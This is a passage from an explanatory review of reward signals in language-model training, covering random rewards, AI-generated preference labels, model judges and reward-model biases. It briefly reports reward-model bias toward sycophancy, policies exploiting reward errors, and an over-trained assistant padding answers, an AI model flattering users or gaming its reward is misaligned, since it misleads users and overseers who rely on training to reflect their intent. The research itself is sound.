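The theory behind this account is less convincing. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ solutions in a group are right. Before the division by the standard deviation, correct rewards give the right solutions a total advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 solutions, this is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Random rewards give the right solutions an average push of zero, so the expected loss is the whole amount. The expected loss is therefore smaller for a strong model, and its accuracy should vary less during training. But an average push of zero doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The formula also gives the same loss for two right solutions as for 14, although Chen and colleagues show that rewards for wrong solutions cause less of the loss in stronger models.

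Random rewards can harm a model even when it starts out mostly right. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. The model became slightly more certain of its outputs, and its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. The random rewards had apparently strengthened a bad way of doing mathematics.

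The choice of prompts also matters. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics prompts. When it trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on MATH-500 and got worse on another mathematics test. Clay and colleagues think a narrow set of prompts concentrates training on what the model already tends to do, whereas a broad set reinforces arbitrary behaviour. The two sets also differed in size, so the difference in results could partly come from repeating the same 100 prompts many times.

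### The same samples, two different models

Models differ both in the solutions they write and in how they respond to training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences using two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. One was saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage of text prediction on higher-quality and more task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of solutions, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times and tested the trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

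| Solutions written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from the same solutions and rewards, so the number of correct solutions that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. The solutions also mattered, since both checkpoints gained more from the ones the mid-training checkpoint generated.

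The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average in its row. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average, less than the 0.6 in the row above. The comparison using the mid-training checkpoint's solutions depends less on a single run. Without its best run, the average gain for the mid-training checkpoint would still be about 11.7 points.

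In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. Some prompts still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Others contained only random tokens. They trained a later mid-training checkpoint 32 times on each kind of prompt, from a starting score of 20.5%. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while no run without it scored above 23% at any point.

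Neither kind of prompt contained a problem, so the model could not have learned the answers to the training questions. The instruction probably brought out the model's usual way of writing solutions, and some runs then happened to reinforce a version that worked on real problems. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

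### When random rewards start to work

Mao and colleagues also trained many checkpoints from across OLMo-2's development, separately with correct and random rewards, and describe three stages. After 34 billion tokens, the model was "dormant" and gained about half a point from either kind of reward. By the end of ordinary pretraining, it was "receptive". Correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. Early in mid-training, it became "autodidactic", or self-taught, and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

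The first two stages are easy to interpret. A model with almost no relevant knowledge can't use feedback, while one with the right knowledge but poor habits can gain a lot from it. A model's accuracy before feedback doesn't always show which kind it is. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training with correct rewards, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

The third stage is less stable. Its average gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged close to no change. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A model could therefore be "autodidactic" at one checkpoint and not at the next.

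Chance may explain part of the average gain, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain 86.5. If random rewards change its habits in arbitrary directions, a few lucky runs can raise the average even though the updates don't favour better habits. But this can't explain the whole gain, because the pretraining checkpoint had even more room to improve and gained much less. The mid-training checkpoint was probably closer to using a good method for these problems.

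The same three stages appeared in OLMo-3-7B, though large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B only became receptive. The timing also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised OLMo-2's score to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but to only 8.5% on arithmetic.

### How much of the gain needs information?

We can estimate how much the information in the reward added by subtracting the gain with random rewards from the gain with correct ones. The difference is only 7.7 of 29.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but about 75 of 79.5 points for OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining. We can therefore infer little about models in general from the Qwen result, even before accounting for the ways random rewards can strengthen the prior.

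Qwen's starting score was also low for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. Shao and colleagues raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8% without training by adding a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt. That is within two points of the score after training on random rewards, and about ten points below the score after training on correct ones. Not every irrelevant prompt helped, but a starting score that depends this much on the prompt can easily make the effect of training look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak and colleagues included *Spurious Rewards* among the seven papers whose starting scores they checked.

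The effect is smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's release, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and all other kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has 30 questions, so differences of less than about two points may be due to chance.

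Another problem is that picking the best of 32 runs by test score introduces information about the right answers, up to $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no such information, provided that nobody uses the right answers to make other training decisions, and this selection breaks that condition. The 68.5% from the random-token experiment is therefore evidence of what the model can reach with a little selection. The average over all runs would measure the effect of random rewards alone.

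### Shuffling human preferences

The same control could work for human preferences. Researchers would keep the pairs of answers that people compared, but pick the preferred answer in each pair by coin toss. In theory, training on these labels should not change the language model. If each answer wins half the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both have the same score, so an ideal reward model would not favor either one.

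Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, leads to the same prediction. It uses the following quantity as the score difference between answers $a$ and $b$, where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one:

$$h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\rho(b)}$$

With random labels, the best value of $h$ is 0, which leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged from the starting model.

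Real training could differ from this because a reward model can memorise a limited set of random labels and then score similar texts in a consistent but arbitrary way. A policy could learn to exploit that pattern, which fresh coin tosses would not have. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that whether a model can learn to exploit the errors matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can make training collapse.

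The survey also shows that a model may be able to learn from a reward that carries little information. In one study it covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all were correct. With 50% reversed, the reward carried no information overall and the model did not learn. If preference training behaves similarly, quite noisy human labels could still steer a model, and training on shuffled labels would help show how much of the result depends on the labels. These mathematics experiments can't measure that dependence for an assistant, because a preference for one reply over another has no answer key.

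## Can a model's own judgements replace human preference labels?

When a task has no answer key, a developer can ask a language model which of two answers is better and train on its reply. This method, called AI feedback, is the most direct way to substitute a pretrained prior for human feedback, because the model provides the label that a person would otherwise provide. Researchers can test it fairly easily by labelling the same pairs both ways, training a model on each set of labels and asking people which model they prefer.

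### From two answers to a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The labelling model receives instructions, a text such as a Reddit post, and two candidate summaries. It writes its reasoning about which summary is better. The researchers add this reasoning to the prompt and read off the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next token. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeat the process with the summaries swapped and average the results. If a summary gets 70% in one order and 50% in the other, its label is 60%.

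A reward model then learns from these percentages. For a label of 60%, its loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, so a label near 50% produces only a small gap. A label that only marks one response as better would keep pushing the scores apart. The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model. Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost about $0.06 at 2023 prices, less than a tenth of their estimate for a human label.

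*Constitutional AI* used a similar method a year earlier to train an assistant to avoid harm. Each labelling prompt included one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response. The model labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness, while people supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, so they still decided which values the model's labels should reflect.

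The labelling model may have learned from human feedback. The main version of *Constitutional AI* used a base model to label harmlessness, and Lee and colleagues used versions of Google's PaLM 2 that had instruction training but no reinforcement learning. Those labels came mostly from the pretrained prior. More recent systems often use chat models such as GPT-4o, whose labels partly reflect the preferences of the people who trained them.

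### Testing AI labels against human ones

In 8,135 comparisons across 24 saved versions of the models, crowdworkers judged the assistant from *Constitutional AI* to be more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the two assistants started from different models, since the one with AI labels had already trained on answers that a model had revised to be less harmful. The older human labels also tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", whereas the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. The human labels therefore taught a somewhat different goal from the one tested. AI feedback makes it easier to change the goal, because a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

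Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test by having the largest PaLM 2 model label pairs that people had already compared. The existing datasets contained about 92,000 human comparisons for summaries and over 40,000 each for helpful and harmless conversation. Human raters then compared the models trained on each set of labels. They completed about 2,000 rating tasks across all the experiments, with three raters for each task.

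| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful conversation | Helpful, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The equal-length columns estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. With or without this correction, the models trained on AI labels and on human labels performed about equally well. For harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels acceptable, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

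The human labels behind the harmlessness result came from the same Anthropic collection effort as those in *Constitutional AI*, so the two papers do not give independent evidence that AI labels are better. Both may have favoured AI labels because this set of human labels was poor.

The summary and helpfulness results are more surprising, because the AI labels often disagreed with people. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted new human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% versus 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% versus 76.0% for helpfulness). Yet people equally liked the models trained with either kind of reward model. The reward models trained on human labels may have been more accurate partly because they learned the habits of those particular labellers, which would not make the answers better for anyone else.

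Even poor labels were useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human choices on summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. When shown the same pair in both orders, it picked the same position both times for 56% of pairs. People still preferred a model trained on the smallest model's labels to the starting model 68% of the time. More labels can make up for random errors, but not for consistent ones. If the errors were random, one label from the largest model would carry about as much information as five from the smallest.

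Lee and colleagues measured the 78.0% only on pairs where the original labeller was confident, and these are probably easier. Their comparison with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people may therefore overstate how reliable the model is relative to a human labeller.

More recently, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap on one task in *RLTHF*. They trained models on either GPT-4o's labels or a full set of human labels, then measured how often each beat its starting model, using another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge. For summaries, the win rates were 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels. For conversation, they were 49.2% and 55.7%, so GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement on that task.

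How a system uses the labels also matters. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained on human preferences do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Strong language models that reason before judging do better on these inputs without extra training, but cost much more to run. Human labels could therefore be more accurate on the labelled pairs and still give worse guidance once the policy starts writing new kinds of answers. Lee and colleagues found a related benefit from skipping the reward model and having the small PaLM 2 model score each answer directly from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting model 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model on the same PaLM 2 model's preferences.

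### How many human labels are enough?

A developer can use both model judgements and human labels. If a model labels three-quarters of the pairs correctly, people could spend their time on the rest, but it is difficult to find the wrong labels without checking them all.

RLTHF uses a reward model to look for AI labels that are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests the label follows a clear pattern and is probably right. Where the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the system reverses it. People judge the doubtful pairs where the disagreement is less extreme. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable, and the cycle repeats.

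In one experiment, Xu and colleagues added human labels for 1% of the full dataset in each of five rounds. They measured how often the reward model matched human choices on new pairs.

| Human labels, as a share of the dataset | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on conversations | 75.0% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy on summaries | 74.7% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.7% |

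The first 1% of human labels raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and the last 1% by less than half a point. When the researchers ran the same five rounds without human labels, accuracy stayed at about 75% on both tasks, because retraining on GPT-4o's own labels did not correct its mistakes. Five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy by only about one point without the repetition and the removal of doubtful AI labels.

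With better settings and 6–7% of the human labels, accuracy reached 89.6% on conversations and 88.0% on summaries, which Xu and colleagues describe as comparable to full human labelling. Labelling a targeted pair raised accuracy about 16 times as much as labelling a random one on conversations, and about five times as much on summaries. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, models trained with the targeted labels beat the starting model more often than models trained on all the human labels did, by 58.1% to 55.7% on conversations and 62.3% to 60.2% on summaries. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method removes some of the noise in human labels.

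The 6% figure is a share of the whole dataset, but the system searched for mistakes in only a quarter of it. People judged about 24% of the pairs in that quarter, roughly the share that GPT-4o gets wrong. The final reward model then labelled the other three-quarters. Much of the reduction in human labels may be possible because a reward model does not need the whole dataset. Testing this would require a reward model trained on the small human-labelled set alone, but the baselines used AI labels alone, AI labels with random human ones, or human labels throughout.

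The accuracy is also unusually high for this kind of data. Lee and colleagues' reward models reached only 72% to 76% on Anthropic's conversation data when trained on all the human labels. A stronger model could explain part of the difference, but the reference labels in the RLTHF experiment may also have been more consistent than ordinary human choices. If so, a developer with noisier labellers might need more than 6%.

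Adding AI labels to a full set of human labels seems less useful. When Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries, a model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, though the difference could be due to chance. So the best evidence for combining the two comes from cases where people correct a model's mistakes.

### Labels for robots

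Robots are a harder test of AI labels because a language model's training data contains far more discussion of good summaries than of good arm movements. Most robot experiments also lack human labels for comparison. They instead use a scripted teacher, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true task reward.

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge text descriptions of a simulated robot arm's movements. On a button-pressing task, it agreed with the scripted teacher only 58.2% of the time, and the robot learned little. Early in training, most clips show the robot failing in slightly different ways, so a pair may have no clearly better clip. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers raised agreement to 64.8%, but the robot still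 didn't succeed.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to write a better movement than the one it preferred, as a list of positions, and trained the reward model to rank this imagined movement above the real one. Agreement rose to 72.3%, because the robot's clips became easier to judge as it improved. Across eight tasks, the full system did about as well as the PEBBLE algorithm with a scripted teacher, though it learned more slowly on some. Without the imagined movements, success rates were much lower in the tasks tested. An imagined movement is closer to a demonstration than to feedback, so GPT-4o-mini's prior contributed much more by describing good behaviour than by judging what the robot did.

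In *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), ten copies of GPT-4o each write a program that scores a clip, and a formula combines the scores into a preference. The programs can then label thousands of pairs at almost no cost, without GPT-4o having to judge each pair. The results were comparable to those from a scripted teacher on most of the six simulated tasks. Using ten programs instead of one improved performance, but increasing the number to 20 made almost no difference.

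A small amount of human judgement helped PrefCLM on the harder tasks. An expert compared 15 pairs of clips, and the system kept only the programs whose choices were similar enough to the expert's. This improved performance on a four-legged robot task and a drawer-opening task, which the programs had not fully solved without help. The expert's 15 answers influenced up to 5,000 machine labels because they determined which programs did the labelling.

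In a separate test of PrefCLM, ten people commented on how a robot arm fed them with a spoon, and the models revised their scoring programs to match. The participants were more satisfied with the robot after the revision than before it. But the robot had also received extra training by then, so the ratings don't show how much the comments contributed.

### A rough reward with human corrections

The prior can also stay in the reward while people correct it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction $r'$ to a reward $r^0$ that exists before training:

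$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's situation and $a$ is its action. For a window-opening task, $r^0$ might increase as the robot's hand gets closer to the window. This gets the hand to the right place but doesn't reward opening the window. The correction, which is trained on preferences, has to add that reward. The prior can be a simple formula like this one, a program written by GPT-5 or a reward learned from demonstrations.

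In simulated tests on a button and a door lock, training on the prior alone led to at most 60% success. Adding preferences from a scripted teacher raised this to 100%. The prior also reduced the number of labels needed. With far fewer labels than usual, PEBBLE's success fell below 60%, while systems that started from a formula or GPT-5's program stayed at 85% or higher. Success still reached 100% when the formula's sign was reversed so that it rewarded the opposite of the right behaviour. The correction receives the prior's value as an input, so it could learn that low values were good.

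Cao and colleagues also tested the method with five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about clips of the window-opening robot. The system with a rough prior learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which started from scratch. This shows that a prior helps when human feedback is scarce, but the experiment had no run with the prior alone, so we can't tell how much the volunteers added. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward, so their answers were not purely their own judgement.

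Wrong labels did much more damage in these experiments than in those with GPT-4o-mini. When 10% of the labels on the button task were reversed, a learner without a prior succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 91% for one that started from GPT-5's program. With 15% reversed, the success rates fell to 2% and 49%. Yet robots trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels still learned the same task, even though it disagreed with the scripted teacher on more than a quarter of pairs. The two experiments used different algorithms, but the kind of mistake probably matters too. A language model is most likely to be wrong when two clips are nearly equal, and ranking those in the wrong order does less harm than calling a clear failure a success.

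### Judgements that need an expert

Most people can judge summaries and button presses. AI labels would save much more money on work that only a few experts can assess, but models are less reliable there. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could choose between AI safety research proposals as experts do. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

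A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and picking the best of several models inflates its score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

The gap between models and people was much smaller in the Gran Turismo experiment, where GPT-4.1 judged videos of racing cars almost as well as people did. One likely reason is that the web contains many opinions about good writing and driving, but few examples of experts choosing between unfinished research ideas. The results on *TASTE* also suggest that a model can become much more capable without getting better at this kind of judgement. If a developer replaced expert labels with a model's on such a task, the new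 labels would be close to random.

### When one model checks another

AI feedback is partly circular, because a model may reward what models already tend to write. The circularity is greatest when a model labels its own answers. Lee and colleagues tested this case for helpful conversation, using the same version of PaLM 2 as both the judge and the starting policy. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time. No person labelled its answers during training, so this gain came from the prior and a short prompt asking for helpful and honest responses. The gain is possible because a model can pick out better answers than it usually writes.

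Such training can improve answers up to the standard that the judge recognises, but it can't reveal where the judge is wrong. This is why RLTHF's accuracy stayed at 75% without human labels. Training can also exaggerate the judge's preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, an assistant trained for too long began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests.

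The circularity is harder to notice when a language model also evaluates the result. Lambert points out that developers use the same kind of model judge to label preferences and to evaluate finished models. Suppose two judges each match people's choices 75% of the time. They agree with each other on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of pairs if their mistakes are independent, and on every pair if they make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar text and similar human feedback are likely to share some faults, so high agreement between them can come from those faults as well as from accuracy.

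This affects the evidence for RLTHF, which found that using 6–7% of the human labels worked better than using all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged models trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the result could reflect biases that the two models share, and people might have ranked the trained models differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, found that model judges often preferred answers that ignored what a user had asked to change. Lee and colleagues used human raters, but their experiment had some of the same problem because a language model helped choose which saved version of each trained model the raters would see.

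Using human judgement only to evaluate the final model takes far fewer comparisons than training on human labels. About 400 independent comparisons are enough to measure a win rate to within five percentage points, whereas the datasets that the AI labels replaced contained tens of thousands.

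## What happens when people disagree with the prior?

Suppose a model's prior would pick the same answer as a person on 80% of pairs. A reward model that ignored the person's labels would still match 80% of them. If a trained reward model matches 85%, including every pair on which the prior and the person agree, it follows the person on only a quarter of the pairs where they disagree. The prior alone would have produced most of that 85%, so a high match rate can make training look more successful than it was.

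When the prior favors what a person wants, we can't tell whether a success came from the prior or from the person's feedback. ICPL's jumping task is therefore better evidence that feedback can steer the result than the tasks in which a robot had to run fast, because the volunteer wanted something GPT-4's rewards rarely produced.

### Love or freedom

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may be biased toward some answers before it is trained on any labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such biases using questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. This ranks tens of thousands of answers, including ones a language model would rarely write. In earlier work with this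 method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a psychologists' dictionary of agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). They tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was of medium size, and it was relative, since the ten top-scoring tokens of a Llama model still included more communion words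 than agency words (3.7 and 2.3 on average, compared with 5 and 0 for a Gemma model).

The same difference appeared in the language models underneath. Gemma and Llama gave these words different probabilities as answers, both before and after instruction training. The formula for the ideal RLHF update also allows a more direct comparison. If we treat model 2 as the result of training model 1, the reward that would have produced it is, up to a constant,

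$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}$$

Christian and colleagues weighted this quantity so that tokens neither model would use counted for little. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" across all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes. The gap mostly grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. Training on about 77,000 pairs brought the two models' scores closer together. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and Llama's rose for communion words such as "families". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference, more than the 65,000 comparisons Stiennon and colleagues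 used to train their summariser.

Even after 100,000 pairs, a reward model built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, still differed from the other two. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models clearly differed from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

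These experiments don't show that reward models go against their labels. The preference data probably contain little evidence about whether love is better than freedom, so something other than the labels has to determine how the models score them. The starting models had already been through instruction training, so some of the leanings could come from earlier feedback at Google and Meta. But the pretrained versions differed in the same direction, which suggests that pretraining explains at least part of the gap.

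### When the reward model rejects the label

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured disagreement with the labels directly. They used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of replies and two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version had learned from three other datasets. The later one had also trained on Anthropic's. Their measure, "alignment resistance", is the share of all pairs in which the later model fails to give the reply that people chose a higher score than the one they rejected:

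$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{pairs with } r(\text{chosen}) \le r(\text{rejected})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The 26% result covers the whole dataset, although the paper's abstract can be read as limiting it to cases where a language model disagreed with the human labels. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements separately, to investigate the failures.

| Reward model's choice, before and after training on the labels | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
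|---|---|---|
| Against the label, then with it | 26% | 74% |
| With the label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Against the label both times | 18% | 34% |
| With the label, then against it | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs, so the last column covers only the other 27%. Assuming those pairs were spread evenly over the four groups, the reward model disagreed with the human label on about 54% of the pairs where GPT-4 also disagreed with the label, and on 14% of those where GPT-4 agreed with it. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labellers'.

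A resistance of 26% is not unusual for this dataset. Lee and colleagues' reward models had similar error rates on it, so much of the resistance may come from noisy labels. Training also brought the model into agreement with people on 26 of the 44 percentage points where it had disagreed. The labels addressed harmlessness often and fairly consistently, and feedback reversed the model's earlier leaning on it. Before training, the model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher.

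### Biases that come from the labels

A reward model can also learn from its labels to prefer the wrong answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers counted how often reward models' preferences differed from the majority vote.

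On average, the models conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of these evaluations. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The pairs were designed to expose biases, so the average doesn't describe ordinary answers. Votes by three people are also noisy. If each voter matches the wider public's preference 75% of the time, the majority matches it about 84% of the time, and even a perfect model would conflict with the majority on about 16% of pairs.

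The training data explain some of the biases. Labellers had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's.

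Part of the exaggeration may come from counting only which answer scores higher, and not by how much. Suppose a reward model correctly learns that jargon gives an answer a 54.4% chance of winning. On pairs that differ only in jargon, it will always score the answer with jargon slightly higher. The count then shows a 100% preference, although the model has learned a weak one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on new pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, because the new pairs pushed the models too far the other way. Better labels can reduce a bias, but this doesn't prove that the original labels caused it, since better labels could also correct a bias from pretraining.

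Separating the base model's effect from the labels' effect requires changing one at a time. Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the base model, so the remaining difference must come from the base. That comparison would miss any bias that Gemma and Llama share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from similar web text. To measure the labels' effect, researchers would keep the base fixed and train on data in which people chose the answer with jargon exactly half the time. Any preference for jargon that remained would be hard to attribute to the labellers' taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does not include this comparison, so its 39.4% combines both effects.

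### The average person and a particular one

A prior can describe people in general and still be wrong about one of them. Experiments with "digital twins", in which a language model answers questions as a specific person would, show that a good average score can easily hide this. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from detailed personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, only modestly better than twins given no personal data and not significantly better than twins given only a person's demographics. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about 0.20. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75 on this measure of accuracy, even though it gives the same answer for everyone.

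In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models fill in a 60-question personality test from a person's Facebook posts. With the posts, the models' answers were not consistently more accurate than their default answers. They predicted people near the middle of a trait better than people at the extremes. When GPT-4 received the person's trait scores instead of the posts, its answers matched the scores fairly consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So the older models in this test were better at expressing an unusual personality than at inferring one.

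Reward models have a similar difficulty. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, invented 288 users by combining answers from the World Values Survey with preferences about style. Without information about the user, the models leaned towards secular values and towards long, confident answers. A full profile of the user's values and style raised the best reward model's accuracy from 42% to about 75%. When given only the relevant preferences, the best models scored above 99%, although the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no errors under that condition. These models could go against their default preferences, but they had trouble finding the relevant preferences among some 200 statements about the user.

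### How many examples does one person need?

Unlike a profile, which describes what a person wants, feedback reveals preferences only through choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested this with simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. When likes and dislikes are equally common, the users have no shared taste for a prior to exploit, which makes this a strong test of what happens when people disagree with the prior.

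Their model first learns a set of features $\phi$ from many users' choices. It then gives each new user $h$ a personal set of weights $w_h$, so that the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h$$

Only the weights have to change for a new person. After ten examples, the model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same number of examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. Thirty examples were enough to specialise the model well, and more helped only slightly. Ten examples could not fully identify a user, because telling 8,192 possible users apart takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers.

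Results for other systems are similar. In *CoPL* (2025), eight labels were enough to infer a new simulated user's preferences, while on controversial pairs most competing methods captured only the common preferences. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the system needed fewer than ten answers from a new user to be 10–15% better than a single reward model for everyone at predicting which responses that user would prefer. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy on data from a chatbot comparison site rose from 59.8% with one pair per user to 72.7% with three, and a fourth pair made no difference.

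These small numbers leave out the labels that other people supplied first. Barreto and colleagues trained their features on about 60,000 labelled examples, so the new user was choosing among patterns the system had already learned. A system trained only on people who resemble each other may need far more examples from someone unlike them.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used eight existing reward models as simulated users, one of which agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For this user, a shared reward model worked poorly, a personalised model that also learned from the other users worked only partly, and a separate model trained on the user's own choices worked well. For new users, the best method performed close to individually trained models after 30 to 300 preference pairs.

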